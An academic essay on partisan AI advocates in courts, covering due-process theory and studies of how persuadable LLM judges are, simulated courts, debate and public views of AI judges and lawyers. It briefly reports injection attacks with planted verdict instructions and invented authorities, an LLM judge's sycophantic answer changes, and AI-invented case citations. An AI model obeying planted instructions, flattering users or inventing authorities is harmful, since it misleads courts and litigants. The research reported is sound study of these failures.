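The US Supreme Court gave no separate weight to dignity in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He could have a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court considered how much the benefits mattered to him, how far an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what it would cost the government. It decided that he had no right to the earlier hearing. Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had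 concentrated on technique instead of asking what values due process serves.

Invented figures can show how these considerations work, since the Court gave none. Officials plan to stop payments to 1,000 people. Giving them all hearings would cost $300 per person, or $300,000 in total, and would correct 30 mistakes that would each have cost somebody $4,000. The hearings aren't worth the expense, because they would save those people only $120,000.

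Ronald Dworkin thought a calculation like this leaves out an injustice. He distinguished the "bare harm" of losing money or liberty, which people suffer whether or not they deserve the loss, from the "moral harm" of losing it unjustly. Someone can suffer moral harm without knowing it. If the moral harm of each mistake is as bad as losing another $6,000, correcting 30 mistakes is worth $300,000, which is just enough to justify the hearings.

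Dworkin still valued hearings only for preventing mistakes. Solum reports that Dworkin thought phrases about treating people as people rather than things state a conclusion without arguing for it. On his view, a hearing does nothing for the 970 people whose results wouldn't change, or for the driver whom the perfect machine convicts. Someone who believes in process values would count a benefit for all 1,000. Even without counting moral harm, that benefit would need to be worth only $180 a person to justify the hearings. Many defenders of process values would object to putting any price on a right.

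The legal economist Louis Kaplow suspects that complaints about procedure are often about losing, since winners seldom complain that they didn't get their day in court. He asks whether anyone would value a hearing if they knew it couldn't affect the decision. Some people apparently would, since experiments have found that people value being heard even after a decision has been made, but how they feel doesn't settle what a court owes them.

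Solum replies that Kaplow has described a hearing that isn't meaningful. Even if a hearing needs some chance of influencing the result, improving results may not be the only reason it is valuable. Similarly, a vote that nobody counts is worthless, but most people don't think the right to vote matters only because elections produce better governments. Solum also answers Dworkin by arguing that if it is unjust to bind people without hearing them, they suffer moral harm even when the decision is correct.

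That answer works only if his argument from legitimacy succeeds, and the argument is weakest in the case of the perfect machine. It is hard to show that the driver has lost something important without relying on the intuition that he has. The dispute matters less in real courts, because nobody can be sure beforehand that a hearing won't reveal a mistake.

### A hearing without partisan control

Even people who agree that dignity requires a hearing may disagree about what kind. Meyerson and colleagues explain that in common-law courts, the hearing required depends on the circumstances. A criminal defendant gets a full oral hearing with a lawyer, while someone refused a licence renewal may only get a chance to write to the officials. We can't tell from the word "dignity" which kind of hearing each case requires. Luban's focus on humiliation is more precise. It gives a reason to condemn the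 silent machine and the lawyer who betrays a confession, but no reason to prefer an English trial to a French one.

Meyerson and colleagues think theories like Duff's and Waldron's concentrate too much on people's ability to reason. They propose a relational account, which also covers people's emotions, their social position and the effect of official treatment on their self-respect. It can explain why it is wrong for officials to treat everyone who claims welfare as undeserving. But officials can be contemptuous or considerate under any procedure, so this account doesn't support partisan control either.

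Inquisitorial courts also give people a hearing. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to countries with judge-led courts, and its right to a fair trial includes a right to "adversarial proceedings". Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that this right obliges judges to disclose the relevant documents the court holds. Despite the name, it doesn't require the parties to run the case. A judge can call and question every witness, as long as both sides can see the evidence and respond to it.

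Duff's theory may even fit a continental criminal trial better, because the accused there usually answers the judge in person. Waldron's idea of a fair procedure includes the rights to have a lawyer, present evidence and confront witnesses. A judge-led court could provide all of these, though one that decides mostly from an official file may not.

A defender of partisan control could reply that people who only answer a judge's questions aren't telling their own story. The judge decides what is relevant and may never ask about what matters most to them. This is a good reason to let people speak without interruption, call their own witnesses and question the court's witnesses. They can do all of that within an official inquiry, so it isn't a reason to abolish the inquiry.

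The dignity argument therefore preserves a significant part of the rights rationale. It supports giving people a loyal representative who follows their instructions, keeps their secrets and presents their account to someone who has to consider it, but not letting the parties decide what evidence the court receives or letting lawyers discredit witnesses they know to be truthful. The argument is also much weaker for companies than for people because a company can't be humiliated, although the employer that sued the waitress for libel may still have had a legal right to a lawyer.

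## Do partisan AI advocates help a decision-maker reach the truth?

If dignity doesn't require the parties to control the evidence, the argument for letting them do so depends mainly on accuracy. Researchers can now test parts of that argument with AI advocates, which are AI systems that argue or act for one party in a dispute. The advocates in these studies are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to instructions. A researcher can have them argue the same appeal many times, for either side, changing only the advocate, which no court could do with human lawyers.

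### Cheap arguments and expensive facts

Economic models suggest that partisan presentation works best when both sides can afford similar searches, and AI advocates could help with part of this. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system in which a prosecution agent and a defence agent draw competing arguments from a criminal case and a logic program checks them against the statutes. An average case took under two minutes and cost about eight US cents. At that price, the tenant whose heating failed could afford to have her case argued as often as her landlord could have his.

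Parties pay for evidence as well as arguments, though. An AI advocate can write about the reckless driver's brakes for almost nothing, but somebody still has to pay a mechanic to inspect them. Cheap arguments may also give the rich new advantages. If a court used an AI judge (a system that decides disputes or recommends decisions), a company could generate a thousand versions of its argument, test them on a copy of the judge and file the one that won most often.

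AI also weakens one reason for using partisans instead of a neutral investigator. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, partisans are cheaper because nobody can see how hard an investigator works. But an operator can record every search an AI system makes, and can tell a neutral system to spend as long on the defence's evidence as on the prosecution's. The record would show whether the searches took place, though not whether they were any good.

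Opposing advocates may also miss each other's errors if both use the same model. Suppose an advocate misreads a statute in 10 of 100 cases. An opponent who makes the same mistake equally often, but independently, will repeat it in about 1 of those 10 cases and can object in the other 9. An opponent running on the same model may misread the statute in all 10, and so may the judge if it runs on that model too.

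The AI advocates in these studies also investigate very little. LexGuard's two agents read the same written account of the case, and neither can ask the pedestrian what she saw. Some other systems can look up statutes and earlier judgments, but they don't investigate what happened. Damaška thought the students in the 1972 tavern experiment heard something closer to closing arguments than to evidence, and the same is true of most AI judges so far.

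### The same case with a different advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argued the case. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each case had at least one dissenting judge, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

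The advocates were GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For half of the arguments, the model received only a summary of the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it also received a summary of the real parties' arguments. The models wrote five versions of each argument, for a total of 1,200.

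The judges were 20 model configurations, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and named the winner.

Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if the choice of advocate made no difference, each should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that even split, or |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n* when two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The measure ranges from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

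Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of trials before one judge and in over 90% before another. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

These figures measure how much decisions depend on the advocate, not how accurate they are, because the cases have no agreed right answer. In cases that do have one, a highly persuadable judge would be certain to make some mistakes. Suppose the stronger advocate argues for the right side in 50 of 100 such cases and wins 75. The judge makes at least 25 mistakes, because even if the advocate wins all 50 cases in which it is right, it also wins 25 in which it is wrong. The judge could make as many as 75 mistakes if the advocate wins every case in which it is wrong and only 25 of the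 others.

Low persuadability doesn't guarantee accuracy. A judge that decides by coin toss has a persuadability of about zero and gets half of its cases wrong. Suttle and Lillis don't treat zero as the ideal, since a judge that no argument can sway hasn't really considered what the parties said.

### Can the judge compare the arguments?

Two further tests help separate judges that hold to their own view from judges that can't tell which argument is better. In the first, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order. In the second, each judge decided a case without hearing any arguments, then decided it again after reading GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. The table gives the results for five judges. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the two later tests.

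| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when the order changed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

In the first column, the small model GPT-5 nano looks even more independent than Gemini. But it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order changed, more often than a coin toss would. It also gave way to most one-sided arguments. It seems to resist good advocates only because it can't tell them from weak ones.

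Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the parties matters a good deal for their judges, and eight of the 20 significantly favoured either the first or the second party. For the best judges, some of the apparent effect may be ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two identical runs would differ in roughly 8% to 15% of trials. The effect of order is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time to reason, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, but changing the order altered 18% of its decisions.

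One result supports hearing both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials after reading a one-sided argument, but in 55% when a user made the argument in reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and think that a second advocate largely removes the problem because there is no longer a single view to agree with. Fuller worried that a judge working alone would hold on to his first theory, but an AI judge in that position may instead drop its first answer when someone disagrees.

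AI judges may also miss conduct that a human judge would stop. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested models that imitated justices questioning a lawyer. Even the best model challenged breaches of courtroom decorum in fewer than 40% of cases, and the models were much worse at challenging an advocate who switched sides. The test covered questioning rather than decisions, but a judge that doesn't notice an advocate switching sides is unlikely to compare the two sides' arguments well.

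The truth rationale also requires that evidence be hard to fake, or that the court know how far to discount evidence that may be fake. Chen and colleagues added misleading material to cases, including invented legal authorities, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a particular verdict. None of it should have changed which statutes applied. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone and 50% of the time against LexGuard, which uses the same model. An advocate can produce such material with almost no effort, so a court that relied on either system would need another way to check the sources.

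### Substance or style?

A stronger advocate might win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which could improve the decision. It might also win by presenting the same points more attractively, which gives the judge no new information. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two effects by having a model argue against itself, with only one side seeing the real parties' arguments.

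The side with that extra material won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, usually by a small margin. Its share of wins ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the largest result was statistically significant by itself. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, seemed to gain more than GPT-5.1. So the legal content of an argument matters, but the experiment can't show how much of a strong advocate's advantage comes from it.

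The differences between countries give a little more support to the view that the substance of the arguments persuades the models. The models probably know American law best and Irish law worst, so they should be better at recognizing a good legal point in an American case. They were more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the variation between countries was statistically significant in only 13.

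Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance. Like the AI judges, both liked GPT-5.1's arguments best, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. Two recent graduates are limited evidence of how senior judges would respond, but the AI judges may well respond to features that lawyers don't consider important.

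Some of those features differ from model to model. All four Qwen judges significantly favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A party who knew which model would decide the case could tailor its submissions to that model without learning more about the dispute.

### Do simulated trials beat a single model?

Other researchers have built simulated courts, mostly for Chinese cases, and compared their decisions with those of real courts. *ASP2LJ* (2025) trained lawyer agents by having them argue against each other in invented cases. In a test on 120 rare but real cases, the system named the correct charge 85.0% of the time, compared with 79.8% without the courtroom argument, a difference of at most about six cases. On a larger set of ordinary cases, GPT-4 working alone did better than ASP2LJ in civil and administrative disputes,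 but ASP2LJ was built on a much smaller model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of adversarial argument.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, made a fairer comparison. Their system, SimCourt, takes a criminal case through five stages, with agents playing the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. They tested it on 200 cases against three other systems. AgentCourt and AgentsCourt are simpler simulations with opposed lawyers, while PLJP has no opposed lawyers and instead analyses the case in steps and retrieves similar ones. All four ran on DeepSeek-V3. In the table, an error of 0.35 means the predicted prison term differed from the real one by 35% on average.

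| Method | Error in prison term | Correct on whether to grant probation | Correct on whether to impose a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.445 | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| AgentCourt | 0.464 | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| AgentsCourt | 0.602 | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| PLJP, no opposed lawyers | 0.536 | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| SimCourt | 0.350 | 73.0% | 83.5% |

SimCourt did best on all three measures. When the researchers removed the simulated trial but kept the rest of the system, its accuracy on probation fell from 73.0% to 50.5%. But PLJP reached 69.0% without opposing lawyers, so a judge can get most of that improvement from more careful analysis. The two simpler simulations made larger errors on the prison term than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unprofessional agents and insufficient interaction, which can confuse the judge.

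LexGuard's results are a similar warning, because opposition improved them only when the system had a reliable way to judge between the arguments. The researchers scored how well it identified the statutes for particular crimes, deducting points for listing wrong statutes and for missing right ones. The full system scored 79.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 alone scored 69.9. Without the module that represents the defence lawyer, LexGuard scored 69.6, so having an opponent seems to help. But without the logic program that checks the arguments, it scored 61.0, well below GPT-5.2 alone. LexGuard was designed around that program, so removing it may have damaged the system in other ways.

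Three legal experts also compared SimCourt's agents with the real participants in 20 recorded trials. In every trial, a majority preferred the simulated defence lawyer's overall performance. The simulated lawyers cited more law and gave fuller reasons, but they did less well on courtroom rules. In one case, the simulated prosecutor asked the defendant leading questions. The ratings measure how well the agents performed with a file that somebody else had prepared. A real defence lawyer may do the most useful work before the trial, by finding something that isn't in the file.

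### When the right answer is whatever the court decided

In all these simulations, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded judgment. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from L4M, an earlier version of LexGuard. A man with previous drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six other tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution agent stressed his record, while the defence agent stressed his confession and the small quantity. The system sentenced him to two years in prison and a penalty of 10,000 yuan. The real court had sentenced him to 14 months and a penalty of 11,000 yuan.

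The benchmark treated fourteen months as the correct sentence, so it scored the system's twenty-four months as wrong by ten. But the statute allowed any term up to three years, so nobody can say that one sentence was true and the other false. The agents also did not argue about whether the defendant had sold the drugs, because both had read an account saying that he had.

Matching the court's verdict is a worse guide to truth when the court got the facts wrong. Dutch courts convicted an innocent man of the Schiedam murder after he falsely confessed. A simulation scored against that verdict would have gained a point for convicting him again from the same file and lost it for doubting the confession. The file may also favor the verdict. For SimCourt, a model extracted the evidence from the same kind of court document that records the judgment, so the agents may never see evidence that the court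 ignored.

Some newer work is even further removed from the facts. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) models a judge, a plaintiff and a defendant, and uses another language model to score the quality of the judgment. *LawThinker* (2026) criticizes most legal agent systems for aiming at plausible outcomes or dialogue without checking the steps of the reasoning. A system that agrees with real courts can help a lawyer predict what a court will do, but its agreement can't show that opposing AI advocates would have corrected the court's mistakes.

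### Two models and a less informed judge

In debate experiments, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers use questions with known answers so they can measure the judge's accuracy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Many human judges went wrong because the single adviser obscured the evidence. Since that adviser was not neutral, the comparison is weak evidence that two debaters would help a judge more than a neutral investigator would.

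Newer results vary with the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker AI judges, but cites an earlier finding that debate succeeds less often as the debating system gets stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that people's judgments improved, while the results for weaker models were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. A fall that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if debate had no effect.

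### Better than a debating champion

AI systems can already argue more persuasively than very skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about policy questions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did, or about 13 points in total.

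This skill doesn't help a court find the truth if it works equally well for either side. Suppose a juror leans three points towards the correct finding. A debating champion argues for it and moves her 8.3 points, while an AI argues against it and moves her 12.9, the average effects in the study. She ends up 1.6 points on the wrong side. Real effects may not add up so neatly, especially when people hear both sides. If the AI argued for the correct finding instead, she would reach it, but again because of the AI's skill as an advocate.

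Two equally persuasive advocates might cancel each other out and leave the juror no closer to the truth. For advocates to help her, true claims have to be easier to defend than false ones, and that advantage has to remain as advocates become more skilled. Results about persuasion alone can't show whether it does.

### Letting AI advocates search

None of these experiments tests the claim that partisans find more evidence. Damaška's proposed experiment with a filmed crime could test it if AI systems questioned the witnesses. In some trials, two opposed advocates would each have a limited number of questions and could withhold whatever hurt their side. In others, a neutral system would have as many questions as both advocates combined and would have to report everything it learned. The same judge would make the findings in every trial.

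Researchers could run the trials with the same model on both sides and again with different models, to see how much shared blind spots affect accuracy. They could also give one side a better model or more questions. If opposed advocates led to more accurate findings only when evenly matched, courts would have a reason to control which AI systems the parties may use, as well as what those systems may do.

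## Does an AI advocate give a person a fair hearing?

A tenant facing eviction may care less about whether AI advocates make courts more accurate on average than about whether someone will argue her case and whether the court will listen. Most experiments on AI and fair procedure study AI judges. Their findings can't simply be applied to advocates, because the tenant might welcome an AI that speaks for her and still object to one that decides whether she keeps her home.

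### What people think of AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man named John Smith, who loses in all of them. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is awaiting sentencing because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he waved a gun at her.

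The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They presented both kinds of judge as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap did not differ significantly between the camera case and the prison sentence case, even though sentencing involved judging blame and ten years of someone's life were at stake. In a second study, which gave 5,086 people only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

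A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. Together they roughly made up for the gap, so people thought an algorithm that offered both was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". But both improvements also raised the human judge's ratings, as the average ratings from the second study show. (They follow from the study's regression results.)

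| | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

The gap was about 0.5 points when neither judge held a hearing and about 0.65 when both did. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that a hearing narrows the gap between two otherwise identical courts. A hearing can offset the gap only if the machine gives people one that they wouldn't get from a human. This may happen quite often, since officials decide many cases on paper, as they did when they stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits.

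The researchers attributed 29% of the gap to beliefs about how accurate the judge was and 27% to beliefs about how thoroughly the judge considered the facts. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments accounted for only 2%. On this analysis, people mostly doubted that the machine would get the answer right, so good evidence of its accuracy might persuade them.

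These percentages are less secure than the gap itself, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs as they did the judges. Someone who dislikes machine judges may call one unfair and then call it inaccurate, and the analysis would treat the second answer as a cause of the first. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge relying on a strong assumption that nobody can verify. The participants also had no case of their own and were guessing how John felt. They answered in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when few could have had a real conversation with a machine.

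Litigants benefit from understanding a decision, but an AI's decision may be hard to explain honestly. In the story, the judge's reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that many AI systems are too complex to check this way, and that an explanation may be a plausible approximation rather than a faithful account of how the system reached its result. A plausible explanation might make a losing litigant feel better about the procedure, but she could then waste her appeal attacking reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

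### A human who barely looks

Few courts plan to hand decisions over to AI entirely, so *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added a third kind of court, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement removed the fairness gap. The researchers told some participants that the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief, and even a minimal review was enough to remove the gap, according to the abstract of a talk on an earlier version (Tinbergen Institute, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2025).

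The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. This may be because a human judge is less reassuring to people who expect human judges to treat them badly, though the finding alone doesn't establish this.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same pattern with 264 participants. People rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, in both the procedure and the treatment of the person concerned. They rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human ones. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between joint and human decisions.

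Other evidence suggests that human involvement doesn't always restore confidence. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people thought an algorithmic decision was fairer if they could contest it, but human oversight had no detectable effect. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, notes that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may make them seem less fair and less dignified to the public.

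Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that their result could be abused. If people are reassured by any human review, however slight, a court can use a nominal reviewer to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". Suppose an algorithm recommends a decision in 1,000 bail cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A judge who spends half an hour on each case needs 500 hours and corrects 60 of the mistakes. A judge who spends half a minute on each needs a little over 8 hours and corrects 5. If the public thinks both courts are equally fair, a court that wants only public approval has no reason to pay for the other 492 hours, even though the quicker review leaves 55 more people with the wrong decision.

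Research on the voice effect raised a similar worry about courts that make people feel heard without using what they say. Here, both litigants and bystanders may be misled, since they usually can't see how long the judge spent on the file. Surveys won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to count how often the reviewer departs from the recommendation and check whether the reviewer is right to do so. Official guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of AI in British courts and tribunals that examined whether that oversight works in practice.

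Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the right to an explanation in the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. Adding a human reviewer can therefore take a decision outside that right. The EU's newer AI Act partly fills this gap because its right to an explanation also covers systems that assist judges.

### What people think of AI lawyers

None of these experiments gave John an advocate. The nearest evidence is about legal advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed 100 people in the UK answers to 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property. ChatGPT had written half of the answers each person saw, and lawyers the other half. People rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

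| | Advice from ChatGPT | Advice from lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader didn't know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Reader knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice, and a second experiment with 78 people repeated this result. People who knew the source rated the lawyers' advice higher than those who didn't know it did, perhaps because the label "lawyer" influenced them, but they had no significant preference between the two.

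People's willingness to act on legal advice is a poor measure of whether it protects their rights. One question came from a person whose local council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited planning law and suggested complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence of the right height usually needs no permission, and that the rules don't limit its colour or material unless the property is in a protected area or a listed building. Somebody who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a right without knowing it existed. Newer models may well give better answers, but a client who can't judge the law will find it just as hard to recognise a bad one.

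Many people trust such advice. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those asked about legal matters, 69% trusted information from AI chatbots at least somewhat, and 19% trusted it very much. They trusted experts, online searches, and friends and family more. The survey recruited people online, so it probably overstates how familiar the public is with chatbots. Enock and Margetts add that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer faces roughly that choice.

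Advice differs from representation, though, because the tenant can ignore advice or check it with somebody else, whereas an advocate speaks in her name and may commit her to what it says. A version of LaTour's experiment could test how people feel about being represented by an AI. Some defendants would have a human lawyer and others an AI advocate, and half of each group would choose their advocate while the court assigned one to the rest. The results would show whether choosing an advocate matters as much as having a human one.

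There is even less evidence from real cases. Sargeant reports that people who represent themselves increasingly use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, outside any official scheme. Her review covered 45 AI tools that British justice bodies were using or developing, and only a small minority had a public evaluation. She found no study of outcomes for people in the UK whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Nobody yet knows whether these people keep more of their rights with AI's help than they would alone.

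### How courts have reacted

Courts have dealt mostly with lawyers who relied on AI carelessly. Schneiders and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer for a man suing an airline over an injury cited cases that an AI system had invented. The court rebuked the lawyer for wasting its time and his opponent's. It could rebuke him because a lawyer is responsible for what he files, even if another person or an AI wrote it.

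In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a video of his argument to a New York appeals court. A young man appeared on the screen and began to address the judges, and one of them asked whether he was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald explained that he had generated the man with AI. The judge had the video stopped and objected that Dewald hadn't told the court beforehand. Dewald later apologized and said he had hoped the avatar would speak more smoothly than he could.

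We can learn little about AI advocates from this incident. The avatar delivered a prepared speech and couldn't have answered a question, and the judge objected mainly to being surprised, which Dewald could have avoided with a sentence in his application. But the incident shows why somebody might want such help. A person who stumbles over his words may reasonably fear that judges will take him less seriously, and the rules already allow people with money to hire somebody who speaks well.

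### A lawyer for people who have none

The second step in the argument from legal rights is that most people can't assert their rights without help, and this is where AI advocates have the most to offer. Sargeant thinks that low-cost tools, available at any hour in plain language and in several languages, could help people recognize that a problem is a legal one. That may be most of the help the tenant whose heating failed needs.

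How much AI help is worth depends on what it replaces. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 tenants with a good defence would find it by themselves. An AI advocate talks 30 of those 300 out of using it but finds it for 420 of the other 700, so 690 tenants raise their defence. A lawyer would find it for 950. The AI therefore protects the rights of 390 more people than no help would, but 260 fewer than lawyers for everyone would.

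Now suppose that legal aid already pays for lawyers for 400 of these tenants. The lawyers find the defence for 380 of them, and 180 of the other 600 find it alone, for a total of 560. If the government replaces legal aid with the AI for everyone, the total rises to 690, but the number among the 400 who had lawyers falls from 380 to 276. The government could truthfully claim to have protected more people's rights, even though many tenants had lost protection. If legal aid had reached more than 60% of the tenants, the total would have fallen too. In either case, more tenants would raise the defence if the government kept the lawyers and gave the AI to everyone else.

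The landlord can use AI too, which makes it harder to answer Luban's objection about clients who get more than their due. A human lawyer who sends the plumber excessive demands for documents has to charge for the time, but an AI advocate can write them for almost nothing. A tactic that only rich clients could afford becomes available to anyone with a grudge. The plumber can have an AI write his replies, but he still has to find the documents.

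### Whose side is the machine on?

The third step in the rights argument is that a helper with divided loyalties will sometimes give up the client's rights. Freedman's examples were lawyers who served the state. An AI advocate may instead serve the company that runs it.

Confidentiality is the most immediate problem. Suppose the reckless driver tells his advocate about the two beers. A lawyer has a duty to keep that secret, and legal privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer to get advice. Those protections were developed for lawyers, and the driver can't assume that they cover what he types into a commercial chatbot. The company may keep a record, and unless the law extends the privilege to such records, the prosecution could ask a court for them. A cautious driver would then tell his AI advocate as little as he would tell a lawyer under Frankel's duty to disclose.

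The company also decides what the advocate will and won't do. It might make the system avoid arguments that would embarrass the company or its business partners, and the client would probably never know. The company can also change or withdraw the system during a case, as Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro while Suttle and Lillis were still testing AI judges.

Some limits would be welcome. For instance, a company might stop its system from using the wrong address to cheat the plumber. If a few companies supply nearly all AI advocates, their refusals will be much harder to get around than one lawyer's, which would answer part of Luban's objection. But the same companies could also refuse an unpopular but legitimate defence, and they would be setting the ethics of advocacy without any say from the courts or a professional body.

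A client also needs somebody to hold responsible. If a lawyer misses a deadline, the client may be able to sue him, and a professional body may discipline him. A person who files an AI's invented cases under her own name has nobody else to blame in court. She is also less able than the lawyer in *Mata* to notice that the cases don't exist. She could have a claim against the provider, but she would need a lawyer to find out whether its terms of service exclude liability.

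An advocate must also follow the client's instructions without always agreeing with the client. A sycophantic AI system may tell the tenant she has a strong case when a good lawyer would tell her to accept the landlord's offer. In a long case, it may also lose track of something she said at the start, such as that she would never agree to move out. Human lawyers make both mistakes too, and an overworked public defender may hardly know the client's name. But the legal profession has at least settled what a lawyer's duty is and who enforces it.

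Most of these defects come from the arrangements around the technology. A legislature could make conversations with an approved AI advocate confidential, forbid the provider from using them for anything other than the case, require the provider to carry insurance, and guarantee that a system remains available until the case ends. A legal aid office could also run a system itself. With rules like these, an AI advocate might be more independent of its provider than some human lawyers are of the companies and courts that send them work. Reliability is harder to legislate for, and somebody would have to test the system on the kinds of clients and cases it will handle.

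### Does it show respect?

The tenant might still feel that the court had fobbed her off with a machine, even if her AI advocate were loyal, discreet and competent.

The best case for an AI advocate starts from the fact that in many courts a tenant would otherwise face her landlord's lawyer alone, with a few minutes to explain herself. The AI can listen to her whole story at any hour, ask what she means, and turn her answers into a defence that the judge can use. Donagan thought that respect for her requires this kind of help. Nobody thinks a court insults a deaf man by letting him use a device to communicate, and the AI advocate likewise only has to convey her account. The respect has to come from the court, which takes that account seriously.

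This case is much stronger if the tenant picked the system, read what it wrote and struck out whatever she disliked. She then had more control than Kaczynski had over the lawyers who planned to present him as mentally ill. On this view, it matters who directs the advocate, not whether the advocate is human, so a brilliant machine that ignored her instructions would wrong her just as Solum's guardian wronged the adult he spoke for.

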